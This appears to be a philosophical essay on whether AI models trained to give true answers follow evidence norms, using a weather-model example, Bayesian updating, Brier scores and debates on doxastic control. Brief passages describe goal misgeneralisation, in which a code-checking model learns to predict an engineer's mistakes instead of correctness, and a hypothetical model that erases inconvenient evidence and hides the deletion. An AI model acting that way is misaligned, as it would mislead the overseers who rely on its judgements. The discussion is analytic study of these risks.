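# Training objectives and evidence norms: do models trained for truth follow the evidence, and does it last outside training?

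## Evidence norms, control over belief and training objectives

A developer can train an AI system to give true answers by rewarding them and penalising false ones, at least on questions whose answers the developer can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. A weather-reporting model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and earns a reward whenever it states one of them correctly. Then someone asks it whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded sunshine, so no answer about it was ever rewarded or penalised. The measurements are still relevant, since a warm, dry afternoon makes sunshine more likely. Will the model base its answer on that evidence?

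Some philosophers hold that truth is the goal of belief, and that this goal moves anything with beliefs to respect evidence. If training for true answers gives a model the same goal, the model should respect evidence too, whatever the evidence is about. Whether that inference works depends on what it means to follow the evidence, what control a believer has over its beliefs, and what a model actually learns from training.

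It also depends on whether a model has beliefs at all, which philosophers dispute. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, uses words such as "belief" to describe how AI systems respond to and evaluate claims, without deciding whether the systems have minds. Here, "belief" has a similarly loose meaning. It refers to whatever internal state plays the role in a model that belief plays in a person, which is roughly to register something as true, change with evidence and shape the model's answers. Perhaps no state in a model plays that role, and on one of the four views below, that is a serious possibility.

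### What it means to follow the evidence

An evidence norm is a standard for how belief or confidence should respond to evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, gave perhaps the plainest one, that the justified attitude towards a claim is the one that fits the evidence a person has. Someone looking at a green lawn in broad daylight should believe there is something green ahead. Nobody has evidence either way on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement.

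Beliefs should follow the total evidence, because a later piece can cancel an earlier one. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the weather station's wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind". A capable model that learns of the fault will stop repeating the reading and will estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) calls such news an undercutting defeater: it removes the reason to trust the reading without showing that the air was moving. A rebutting defeater, such as a report of gales from a second station, directly supports the opposite conclusion. People can also disagree about what belongs in the total. Loi argues that when nobody can check a claim directly, facts about who is making it, and what they stand to lose by making it, are evidence, so a rule that a model must always ignore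 the source would discard some evidence.

Bayesian epistemology studies the norms for degrees of confidence. Most Bayesians accept two: these degrees should obey the laws of probability, and new evidence should change them by a procedure called conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a version in which one sets confidence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up confidence in the remaining ones by a common factor until the total is one.

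Suppose the weather model starts with confidence 0.5 that the sun was shining, and a warm reading has probability 0.6 if the sun was shining and 0.4 if it was not. The model then receives a warm reading.

| Possibility | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, warm reading | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Sun, no warm reading | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0 |
| No sun, warm reading | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
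| No sun, no warm reading | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0 |

The two surviving possibilities held 0.50 between them, so each doubles. Bayes' rule compresses the same steps into one line:

P(sun | warm) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

The evidence is weak, so a model that starts at 0.5 should update only modestly. Moving to 0.95 would violate the norm, and so would staying at 0.5.

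Bayes' rule does not supply the starting point. A model that began with a confidence of 0.2 and moved to about 0.27 after the same reading would have obeyed the rule just as well. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading confidence evenly unless there is a reason not to. Unless the objective Bayesians are right, two models can both follow the evidence and still disagree about the sunshine, so a model's answer alone is a poor test of whether it follows the evidence, and a better test is how the answer changes when the evidence does.

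A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about six in ten of the claims to which it gives 0.6 are true. This norm applies to a whole run of answers, and a model can meet it while ignoring evidence. If half of all days are sunny, a model that gives sun a probability of 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores evidence such as the temperature.

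Following these norms doesn't guarantee true beliefs. If a model's probabilities are right, there was no sun on four in ten of the days when it puts sunshine at 0.6. A model that answers "sunny" on all of those days will be wrong on 40% of them, even if it handled the evidence correctly. Philosophers give a more extreme example, in which a careful thinker lives in a world where a demon fakes every experience. Nearly all of that thinker's beliefs about the world are false, but many philosophers judge the thinker no less rational for it. So a model can follow the evidence and still get any single answer wrong, and developers usually reward single answers.

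### Kinds of control over belief

Doxastic control is a believer's control over its own beliefs. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, explains why it matters to a discussion of evidence norms. Calling a belief irrational also criticises the believer, and many philosophers think this criticism is appropriate only if evidence norms can influence that believer. If so, something about believers must ensure that these norms can influence them. Owens calls the task of identifying it "the problem of doxastic control".

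Direct choice would be the power to believe something just by deciding to, as most people can picture a pink elephant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary philosophers doubt that people have this power; William Alston influentially argued that nobody could believe an obvious falsehood on the spot, even for a fortune. Defenders of direct choice often cite cases where the evidence is finely balanced. For example, someone walking towards a blurred road sign may reach a point where the evidence equally supports believing that it reads "Exit 15" and withholding judgement. Blake Roeber argues that the walker can then choose between the two.

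Hardly anyone disputes that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* gives the example of a person in a dark room who believes that the light is off and can change that belief by flipping the switch. Looking something up works similarly. Slower methods, such as changing what one reads and whom one spends time with, are less reliable. Pascal advised the would-be believer to attend mass and take holy water, but doing so may never produce belief in God.

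Responsiveness to reasons is a different kind of control, and it doesn't involve choosing what to believe. Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, illustrates it with an urn of a hundred balls. Tia draws ninety-nine, all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same ninety-nine, but he becomes confident because of a hammer blow to the head. Both have the confidence that their evidence supports, but only Tia's comes from the evidence, through her belief that the last ball is black if the others were. According to Kearl, this is why Tia exercises control and Ham does not. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, also argues that people have agency over their beliefs but cannot believe at will. She thinks they cannot intend at will either.

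Feldman and Conee doubt that assessing a belief requires the believer to have any voluntary control over it. Their example is a paranoid man whose uncontrollable desire for attention makes him believe, without evidence, that someone is spying on him. He deserves no blame, but his belief is still unjustified. This seems the more useful view to take of AI systems, because we can ask whether the weather model's confidence follows the evidence without settling whether the model deserves blame.

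Each kind of control has a rough counterpart in a model. A chatbot can write as if the United States were still a British colony when a user asks it to, but this is closer to acceptance than to belief. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean acting as if a claim were true. A model that runs a web search changes its evidence, much as the person at the light switch does. A model is responsive to reasons if its confidence in sunshine rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because of the warm reading. Ham's case is a warning for anyone who tests for this, because a model might reach 0.6 without using the thermometer reading, for instance by repeating a figure common in its training data. Its answer would look the same as one based on the reading.

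### Objectives, goals and honesty

The training objective is the loss or reward that training adjusts a model to improve. Language models are usually trained on more than one. In pre-training, the objective is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers often use people's ratings of the model's answers to build a reward, then adjust the model to score higher on it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that the pre-training objective concerns text directly and the world only indirectly. A false picture of the world would meet this objective if it predicted the text well. Ratings can add a reward for truthfulness, although they concede that this reward may be more closely connected to what the raters believe to be true.

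Developers can also base an objective only on what they can observe. Friedl and colleagues give the weather model a reward of 1 when its answer matches the relevant measurement and 0 otherwise. That formula cannot include sunshine, because the developers have no record of it.

The training distribution is the range of inputs and situations a model was trained on, and anything else is out of distribution. If the weather model learned from reports with temperatures around 10°C, reports from a hotter country, with temperatures around 20°C, may fall outside it. The question about sunshine is much further outside, because its topic is new. Confidence that a model will cope with hotter weather does not automatically extend to new subjects.

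The goal a trained model pursues, its learned goal, may differ from its training objective. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that happen never to be wrong. The model can score perfectly by predicting either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contains no such code. If the model then competently predicts the engineer's mistakes, it exhibits goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit on new inputs of a goal that matched the objective only during training.

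Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one believes to be true. In the sunshine example, a model with confidence 0.6 in sunshine that answers "sunny" is honest even if the day was overcast. If it answers "not sunny" and the day was overcast, it is truthful but dishonest. Neither term describes how the model arrived at 0.6. If the same warm reading had moved it from 0.5 to 0.95, the model would be handling evidence badly, but "sunny" would still be an honest answer and, on most such days, a true one.

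### The five links in a guarantee

A characteristic goal is a goal that a thing has by being the kind of thing it is, as some say truth is the goal of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* records a long disagreement over whether to take this literally, as a purpose or a function, or as a way of talking about a norm. According to the guarantee argument, a system whose characteristic goal is truth must be motivated to follow evidence norms. For that to yield a promise about a model trained to be truthful, five things have to hold:

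1. The training objective rewards following the evidence.
2. The model acquires truth as its goal.
3. That goal motivates the model to follow the evidence.
4. The model is able to comply: it can recognise the evidence and adjust its confidence to match.
5. All of this holds on new inputs as well as on the training distribution.

Anyone who offers the guarantee for AI has to accept all five links. The third comes from the philosophical argument. In Owens's statement of that argument, which he goes on to reject, evidence norms are guidance for reaching a goal that all believers have, so anyone with no motivation at all to follow them would lack the goal and would not be a believer. The fifth link then seems to need almost no further argument, because a believer does not stop being one when the subject changes. The first two are extra premises needed for machines, since philosophers apply the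 argument to believers who already have the goal and do not address how training could instil it.

Epistemic instrumentalists hold that we have reason to follow evidence norms only because doing so serves our goals. They can accept the first two links and the fourth, but they deny that the third holds unconditionally. On their view, a goal of truth gives a model reason to follow the evidence only on questions that the goal covers and where following the evidence is a good way to reach the truth. On a new question that fails either condition, the model no longer has that reason, so the fifth link fails too.

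Researchers who worry about goal misgeneralisation say that no one can count on the second link. They can grant that the objective rewards following the evidence, and that a model with truth as its goal would be motivated to follow it. But the code-checking model may still have learned to predict the engineer. They also accept the fourth link, and it is part of what worries them, because the model's skill with evidence can carry over intact to new inputs while the model pursues the wrong goal there, so the fifth link fails.

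The broadest doubt is that language models have no single goal of truth, and perhaps no beliefs either. People who hold this view reject the second link. They also question the first, because so much of training rewards predicting text, and they think the third has nothing to apply to. The fourth can survive, since a model might be good at weighing evidence as one skill among many. How far that skill extends to new inputs is then an empirical question. Hofweber and colleagues partly agree with this view. They think that purely pre-trained models generally lack beliefs, but that fine-tuning for truthfulness may make truth part of what a model's internal states are for, and so turn some of them into beliefs.

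## The argument that a system with truth as its goal must follow the evidence

The guarantee argument began as an answer to the problem of doxastic control, which is how evidence norms can influence what people believe. In 1988 the American epistemologist William Alston concluded that there are no duties of belief, because people cannot choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. Defenders of evidence norms reply that people have a kind of control over their beliefs that does not involve choosing. They must then explain what moves a believer to exercise that control, and some answer that the goal of truth does.

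### Alston's case against duties of belief

Alston was attacking the view that a belief is justified when holding it breaches no duty. Nobody has a duty to do something unless they can control whether they do it. A handout from a Harvard seminar, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), distinguishes three grades of control that Alston considered. People have basic control over things they can simply do, such as raising an arm. They have immediate control over things they can bring about right away by doing something else, such as opening a door. They have long-range control over results that take repeated effort, such as losing weight.

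Alston argued that people have too little control of any kind over their beliefs. Turp (2013), in *Belief, Truth and Virtue*, quotes his example of someone trying to believe a claim by an act of will. The person can say the sentence with conviction, or imagine it written across the sky while a choir sings Mozart, and will still not believe it. People have little immediate control either. They can look for more evidence or think for longer, but that rarely changes what they believe about, say, a truck in front of them. Even when it does change a belief, almost nobody investigates to reach a view they have picked in advance. Over the long run, people can avoid awkward evidence, keep company with believers or try hypnosis, but Alston thought these methods fail too often to count as control.

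Alston also considered whether the duties might apply instead to the actions that shape beliefs, such as checking a source or training oneself to distrust gossip. On this view, a belief is unjustified if the person would not have held it had they met all of these duties. He rejected this view because someone can meet every such duty and still form beliefs in a way that is unlikely to lead to the truth.

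Alston argued that because people cannot voluntarily believe obvious falsehoods, they have no voluntary control over believing obvious truths either, since control means being able to go either way. But according to the handout, going the other way on an obvious truth only requires not believing it, which is less than believing its opposite. A larger problem is that if duties require voluntary control, reasons seem to require it too, by the same logic. People who could not believe voluntarily would then have no reasons to believe anything, and rain on the window would be no reason to believe that it is raining. That is very hard to accept, so the mistake is probably to assume that the relevant control has to be voluntary.

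*Ought to Believe* (Chrisman, 2008) reduces the puzzle to two observations. Nobody can simply decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, however large the reward. Yet some claims about what people ought to believe are plainly true, for example that someone who is reading ought to believe that they are reading. A good reply to Alston has to be consistent with both observations.

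### Control that involves no choosing

McHugh's *Attitudinal Control* sets out the puzzle as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) norms govern beliefs; (2) if norms govern beliefs, people can be responsible for their beliefs; (3) responsibility for beliefs requires the same kind of control that people have over their actions; and (4) people don't have that kind of control over their beliefs.

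McHugh denies that responsibility requires the same kind of control. His best evidence is that we lack such control over our intentions too, yet we are responsible for them. Suppose someone offers a fortune to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not they drink it. A person who sees no reason to drink the toxin cannot form the intention, however much they want the money. But we can fairly blame someone who intends to betray a friend, even if they never get the chance. If norms can govern intentions without voluntary control, Alston needs a further reason to think that they cannot govern beliefs.

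McHugh's own account requires the capacity to respond to reasons, which has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to change one's beliefs to match them. Someone with a paranoid delusion lacks receptivity, since they reinterpret every piece of counterevidence as support. Someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice but cannot shake it off lacks reactivity. Both capacities concern what a believer would do across a range of situations, so a person can have them and fail to use them. McHugh accepts that someone can be responsible for a belief that came from wishful thinking, as long as they would have resisted it in some situations. This is a strength for his purposes but a serious gap for anyone who wants a guarantee that a believer will follow the evidence, because a believer can have all the control he requires and still believe against the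 evidence.

Hieronymi explains why this control is so direct, even though it isn't voluntary, by separating two questions. A detective may ask whether the butler is guilty, and his desire for revenge is a reason to think that he is. She may also ask whether it would be good to believe that he is guilty, and a threat to her life might be a reason to think so. Once she concludes that he is guilty, she already believes it and has nothing left to decide or carry out. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. Settling the second question gives her only an opinion about the belief, or an intention to acquire it. To acquire it, she would then have to act on her own mind, much as she might act on a coffee cup by moving it. Hieronymi calls this managerial control.

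Goals and evidence can work together. Suppose someone can't sleep because they are worried about whether their friends got home through a storm. Wanting to sleep is a good reason to phone the friends, but it isn't a reason to believe they are safe. The person gets a reason to believe that only if the friends answer the phone at home.

Hieronymi's distinction also counters a common defence of believing at will. The philosopher Sharon Ryan says that people's failure to change their beliefs for a reward proves nothing, since she does change her beliefs when she has good reason to. Chrisman replies that if people decided what to believe, a large reward would be an excellent reason to change a belief. The reward doesn't change anyone's belief because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

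Matthias Steup still calls some beliefs free. On his view, a belief is free if it responds to evidence, without prejudice or hypnosis, just as a walk in the park is free if it responds to practical reasons, without coercion or manipulation. In *Believing intentionally*, Steup (2017) goes further and contradicts Alston. He describes people who have reasons on both sides, deliberate about which attitude to take, and then acquire it because they decided to. Chrisman accepts that Steup's distinction between two classes of belief is real, but denies that it removes the conflict between having duties about what to believe and being unable to choose what to believe.

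Chrisman's own solution is that some things ought to be a certain way even though they have no direct control over it. He takes the idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished rules of criticism from rules of action. In Sellars's example, a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, and the people who look after it ought to make sure it does. This fits the weather model well. Its confidence in sunshine ought to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after a warm reading, and its developers ought to build it to respond that way. On this view, the "ought" is a standard for judging the model and implies a duty for its developers, but it doesn't mean the model has any motive to do so.

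Kearl explains how control over belief works in more detail by comparing conditional beliefs, such as Tia's belief that the last ball in the urn was black if the others were, to intentions. Just as an intention is a plan for acting, a conditional belief is a plan for thinking, which records what the believer takes to be evidence for what. Kearl adds that Tia could have let a longing for colourful balls sway her towards the opposite conclusion, and that she would still have been making an inference, though an irrational one. Like McHugh, he allows that believers can have control and use it badly.

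### How the aim of belief supplies a motive

The phrase "belief aims at truth" comes from Bernard Williams, who used it to explain why people cannot believe at will. If someone could acquire a belief just by choosing to, they would know they could acquire it whether or not it was true, and Williams thought they could not then regard it as one of their beliefs. Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe something when it would be useful. They immediately forget doing this, so the belief feels like any other. Hieronymi thinks the example defeats Williams's argument, although she agrees with his conclusion. The Credamites show that a believer could regard all its beliefs as aiming at truth and still have acquired some of them for other reasons.

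David Velleman turned the slogan into an account of what belief is. Another handout from the Harvard seminar, *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), presents his view that people accept a claim, or treat it as true, when they believe, suppose or imagine it. On this view, acceptance is belief only if something regulates it for truth, either the person's intention to accept only truths or a cognitive mechanism that natural selection, education or training has shaped for the same purpose. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) explains that the account has to include mechanisms because many beliefs come from processes such as perception, in which nobody is pursuing a goal. Mechanisms are the most promising part of the account for AI, because a model would not need intentions to have beliefs if it had a mechanism of the right kind, which training can produce.

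Other philosophers, including Ralph Wedgwood, read the slogan as a norm under which a belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this norm to the rules of chess. A move counts as a chess move only if the rules apply to it, and a state counts as a belief only if the norm of truth applies to it. But a rule can apply to someone who ignores it. Turp, who also thinks that truth is a norm of belief, separates normative force from motivational force. Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion but may still fail to draw it. So if the aim of belief is only a norm, we can use it to identify a model's errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid them. A guarantee would require either Velleman's regulation or some way for the norm to motivate the model.

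Nishi Shah observes that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, the question immediately gives way to whether it is true. Someone wondering whether to believe that it will rain looks at the sky and does not ask whether the belief would be pleasant. Philosophers call this transparency. Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, so people who deliberate in this way treat only evidence as able to settle the question. Shah explains transparency by arguing that anyone who asks what to believe is using the concept of belief, and that part of this concept is that a belief is correct only if it is true.

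Shah's explanation is open to doubt. In the seminar handout's comparison, a chess player wonders whether to move a bishop to a certain square. Learning that the move is correct doesn't settle whether to make it, because other moves may be correct too, or the player may have a reason to break the rules. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue more generally that a norm of truth fails to explain transparency. The guarantee doesn't depend on Shah's explanation, as long as transparency is real. But transparency concerns conscious deliberation about what to believe, and many beliefs form without such deliberation.

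One could hold instead that responding to evidence is part of what belief is. Helton reports that many philosophers think so but rarely argue for it. This view also leaves open how much a belief has to respond to evidence, and Shah used that question to pose a dilemma for Velleman. If a state is a belief only when truth-tracking mechanisms regulate it entirely, then the products of wishful thinking are not beliefs, although they certainly seem to be. If partial regulation is enough, then beliefs can by nature respond to things other than evidence, and Velleman can no longer explain why people who deliberate treat evidence alone as relevant.

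The same dilemma applies to the guarantee. If belief requires complete regulation for truth, then anything with beliefs trivially follows the evidence, as far as its mechanisms work. But nobody could then know that a model had beliefs without first knowing that it followed the evidence, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. If partial regulation is enough, a model can qualify as a believer much more easily, but we can then conclude much less about whether it follows the evidence.

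Castro (2018), in *The Sources of Epistemic Normativity*, defends the weaker requirement. He argues that when people deliberate, they consider what they take the evidence to be, which may differ from what it is. A wishful thinker can therefore sincerely ask what is true while misjudging the evidence. This seems to describe wishful thinking well. It also means that a system can have truth as its goal, ask the right question every time and still handle evidence badly. To guarantee that such a system follows the evidence, the argument needs a separate premise about how well the system recognises evidence.

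Castro also answers an objection he credits to Owens. Someone who guesses the capital of a distant country wants to get it right, just as a believer does, but nobody criticises a guess for lacking justification. Wanting the right answer therefore doesn't seem enough to make evidence norms apply. Castro replies that beliefs aim to be true non-accidentally, and a lucky guess is true by accident. If he is right, the argument guarantees that a model must follow the evidence only if the model acquires a more demanding goal than giving correct answers.

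Despite these difficulties, the aim of belief connects a believer to evidence in a way that control alone does not. Castro finds it plausible that anyone who aims to believe truly is rationally required to have justified beliefs. Vermaire (2024) describes a popular proposal that inference also aims at truth. In his example, Winifred infers from her existing beliefs that she cannot buy gin that day, and according to the proposal, she does so in pursuit of the truth. If inference always has that goal, a reasoner has it on every subject it reasons about.

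### From people to AI systems

*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) supplies much of what the argument needs to apply to machines. Ma and Valton think that a state is a belief because of its function, much as a hard drive is a hard drive because it stores data for a computer, whether it is made of metal platters or silicon chips. For example, a bank's algorithm that rates an applicant as likely to default, and then refuses the loan, is disposed to act as if the rating were true. Ma and Valton would accept calling the rating a "belief-like state" instead, since they expect that most of their conclusions would still hold.

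Ma and Valton ask whether AI systems could be responsible for their beliefs, and they consider two excuses that people have. One is that human reasoning is limited. People have little time, forget things and make well-known mistakes, such as ignoring how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it. Ma and Valton argue that AI is, at least in principle, less limited in all these ways because it processes information faster, has a larger memory and commits fewer fallacies. They note that some AI systems also take shortcuts to save computing power.

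The other excuse, from Alston, is that people cannot choose what they believe. Ma and Valton suggest that future AI systems might have more voluntary control over their beliefs than people do, because a system could delete information from its memory, and people cannot forget things at will. They infer that AI might one day bear more responsibility for its beliefs than humans bear for theirs. But they add that the systems of 2023 lacked the kind of agency that responsibility requires, so responsibility for those systems' beliefs generally lay with the people who designed or deployed them.

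The point about limited reasoning supports the guarantee, since a system with more memory and fewer biases is better able to do what the evidence requires. The point about deletion does not clearly help. Deleting a memory is what Hieronymi calls managerial control, and it can be used to escape evidence as easily as to respond to it. Suppose the weather model erases the warm reading and its confidence in sunshine drops back to 0.5. That figure fits the remaining evidence only because the model deleted the rest. If it also erased the record of the deletion, it would be in the position of a Credamite, whose belief looks sound from the inside but was formed in a way that had nothing to do with truth. Direct control over belief therefore makes a system more likely to follow the evidence only if doing so is already one of its goals.

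Ma and Valton do not guarantee that a system with truth as its goal will follow the evidence, and they would probably not want it to follow the evidence alone. They think that moral and practical considerations should sometimes affect what an AI system believes. For instance, a medical algorithm should need stronger evidence to conclude that a patient has a deadly cancer than that a patient has flu. The philosophers of belief do not discuss what training could do to a machine, so the argument for AI has to combine their work with Ma and Valton's.

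Suppose that training for true answers builds mechanisms into a model that regulate what it treats as true. Velleman counts treating a claim as true under such regulation as believing it, so on his account the model is a believer and truth is its characteristic goal. A believer settles whether to believe a claim by settling whether it is true, and only evidence bears on that, so the goal motivates the model to follow the evidence. The model is still a believer on new subjects, so it keeps the goal and the motive there. The argument also assumes that the training objective rewards following the evidence and that the model can do so. If all this is right, the weather model will use the warm reading when someone asks about sunshine.

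The argument is stronger in this form than it may first appear. The model does not have to choose its beliefs, because responding to reasons is control enough, or have conscious intentions, because Velleman allows mechanisms to regulate beliefs. The argument also explains why good behaviour should extend to new subjects, while a habit of answering well about temperature might not.

The argument also requires training to produce a mechanism that regulates everything the model treats as true. Even setting aside goal misgeneralisation and the instrumentalists' objection, training might produce one that regulates only answers about temperature, rainfall and wind. The step from the goal to the evidence is the most philosophical part of the argument, and mathematics can make it much more precise.

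### Accuracy and the Brier score

A degree of confidence such as 0.6 can be more or less accurate, even though it is neither true nor false. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is the square of the difference between the degree of confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who has 0.6 confidence in sunshine scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the sun shines and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not.

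Suppose the weather model's confidence in sunshine is 0.6. It can work out the penalty it should expect from any report by weighting the two outcomes. If it reports 0.6, the expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

If it reports 1, it scores a perfect 0 when the sun shines and the maximum of 1 when it does not:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Exaggerating therefore makes the expected penalty much worse. The same is true of any departure from 0.6, in either direction. If the model's confidence is p and it reports r, the expected penalty simplifies to

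p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The model cannot change the first term on the right, which reflects how uncertain it is. The second term is smallest when r equals p, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting its real probability. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Whether a goal of accuracy favours stating the right degree of confidence depends on how accuracy is measured, and some measures that look as sensible as the squared penalty do not favour it. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, instead of its square. With a confidence of 0.6, a report of 0.6 would have an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 1 would have an expected penalty of 0.40. A model that minimised this penalty would report 1 whenever its confidence was above one half.

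The Brier result assumes that the agent has a definite probability for the claim and may report any number from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the agent cares only about its expected score and that its report does not affect what happens. It does not assume that the agent's probability is based on evidence. Ham, who became confident because of a hammer blow, would also get his best expected score by reporting the confidence that the blow gave him. The result therefore supports honesty about one's confidence, but evidence norms also require that confidence to be based on evidence.

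### Accuracy and updating on new evidence

In *Justifying Conditionalization*, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) connected the goal of accuracy to the use of evidence. They considered an agent that is about to learn something and must choose a policy, which sets its confidence after each thing it might learn. They compared policies by their expected accuracy, calculated with the probabilities the agent has beforehand. Under the Brier score, or any other proper scoring rule that gives an agent's own probabilities a strictly better expected score than every alternative, conditionalization has higher expected accuracy than any other policy.

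In the earlier weather example, Bayes' rule raised the model's confidence in sunshine from 0.5 to 0.6 after a warm reading. By the same rule, its confidence should fall to 0.4 after any other reading. The two kinds of reading are equally likely. Here are four policies with their expected Brier penalties.

| Policy | Confidence in sun after a warm reading | Confidence in sun after any other reading | Expected penalty |
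|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bayes' rule | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Ignore the thermometer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Overreact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Treat the reading as proof | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

Bayes' rule gives the lowest expected penalty, but it beats ignoring the thermometer by only 0.01 because the evidence is weak. Overreacting to the reading is far worse than ignoring it. With a more informative thermometer, one that read warm on 90% of sunny days and 10% of the others, Bayes' rule would bring the expected penalty down to 0.09, while ignoring the reading would still give 0.25. An agent that cares about accuracy therefore has only a slight incentive to use weak evidence, but the incentive grows as the evidence gets stronger.

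Bayes' rule gives the lowest expected penalty because a policy's expected penalty is an average over the readings the agent might get, so the agent can find the best policy by finding the best response to each reading separately. The agent's earlier probability of sunshine given a warm reading was 0.6, so under a proper scoring rule, the best probability to adopt after a warm reading is 0.6. The same holds for every other reading, and responding this way to all of them is conditionalization.

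This also makes precise Kearl's idea that conditional beliefs are plans for thinking. Before the reading arrives, the model's confidence in sunshine given a warm reading is already 0.6. Conditionalization means carrying out that plan. Greaves and Wallace show that, by the agent's own probabilities, no other plan has as high an expected accuracy.

An agent that actually chooses its confidence to maximise expected accuracy needs no separate desire to respect evidence, because pursuing that goal amounts to conditionalizing. The argument therefore avoids Turp's worry about norms that fail to motivate, and it doesn't depend on whether Shah is right about the concept of belief.

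But the agent in the proof is idealised. Its starting probabilities already obey the laws of probability, and it can adopt any policy that depends only on what it learns, without using any time or computing power. It also has a complete list of the things it might learn, and it will learn exactly one of them, recognise which one and be certain of it. These last conditions can easily fail. If the thermometer can jam, a reading of "warm" does not establish that the air was warm, and the agent's list has to include the possibility of a fault. A model that never considered that possibility could follow its policy perfectly and still be badly misled.

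The comparison also takes place before the reading arrives. Greaves and Wallace prove that conditionalizing is the best plan from that point of view, but an agent could make the plan and then fail to carry it out. They do not say which probabilities the agent should start with.

Finally, the agent's goal has to include accuracy on the question at hand. Suppose the weather model minimises an expected penalty that covers only temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its confidence in sunshine affects that penalty only where it helps the model estimate one of the three. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, answers of 0.6 and 0.95 have the same expected penalty, so the theorem gives the model no reason to prefer the one that fits the evidence.

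## The view that evidence norms bind only when they serve a goal

Epistemic instrumentalists think that people have reason to follow the evidence only where doing so serves their goals. On this view, someone with no stake in a question is in much the same position as the weather model when its penalty leaves out sunshine. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, contrasts instrumentalism with intrinsicalism, which holds that evidence is a reason for belief whatever the believer wants, and that nothing deeper explains why.

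Part of instrumentalism's appeal is that it seems to make evidence norms less mysterious. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought epistemology could give advice as engineering does, by finding out which methods lead to truth or successful prediction. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, doubts that this removes the mystery. Instrumentalists explain why evidence gives us reasons by assuming that goals give us reasons, and he sees this as no more scientific than assuming that evidence gives us reasons directly.

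If instrumentalists are right, the third link of the guarantee fails on any question where following the evidence does not serve the goal of truth.

In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard distinguishes two claims that go by that name. The first, about what evidence norms require, is that being rational in one's beliefs just is taking the means to goals such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. The second, about the norms' authority, is that we have reason to obey them only to the extent that this serves our goals, which may include practical ones. He compares evidence norms to a law that applies to all adults, since someone can be subject to the law and still ask whether they have any reason to obey it. Similarly, a model's answer could violate an evidence norm even if the model had no reason to comply.

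### Truths that nobody cares about

Thomas Kelly published the best-known objection to instrumentalism in 2003. He has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and a true belief about it would serve none of his goals. But if he came across strong evidence that Russell was, he would have a strong reason to believe it, the same reason as someone who had gone looking for that evidence. Philosophers call this the "too few reasons" objection, because instrumentalism seems to leave out reasons that people plainly have.

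Kelly also describes people who would rather not know. In Côté-Bouchard's version, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and is trying to avoid hearing how it ends. A colleague announces that a character dies. Believing this ruins Max's evening, but it still seems that he should believe it.

Some instrumentalists reply that everybody has a general goal of believing the truth, which covers even Russell's handedness. Worsnip answers that such a goal would give him reason to investigate every truth, including the number of unicycles in Mexico City, which he has no serious reason to do. But if someone gives him strong evidence that there are 5,327, he does have reason to believe it. Sharadin adds that one cannot defend the general goal by insisting that people like Kelly are impossible if the only ground is that everyone must have a reason to follow the evidence.

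A bolder version of this reply is that having the goal is part of being a believer. The guarantee argument relies on the same claim. Sharadin mentions it only briefly and says he finds other philosophers' criticisms of it convincing. One of his worries is that instrumentalism was attractive because it easily answered questions about authority, and it would lose this advantage if it relied on a goal that people have whether or not they recognise it. His case against a universal reason therefore depends on this claim about believers being false.

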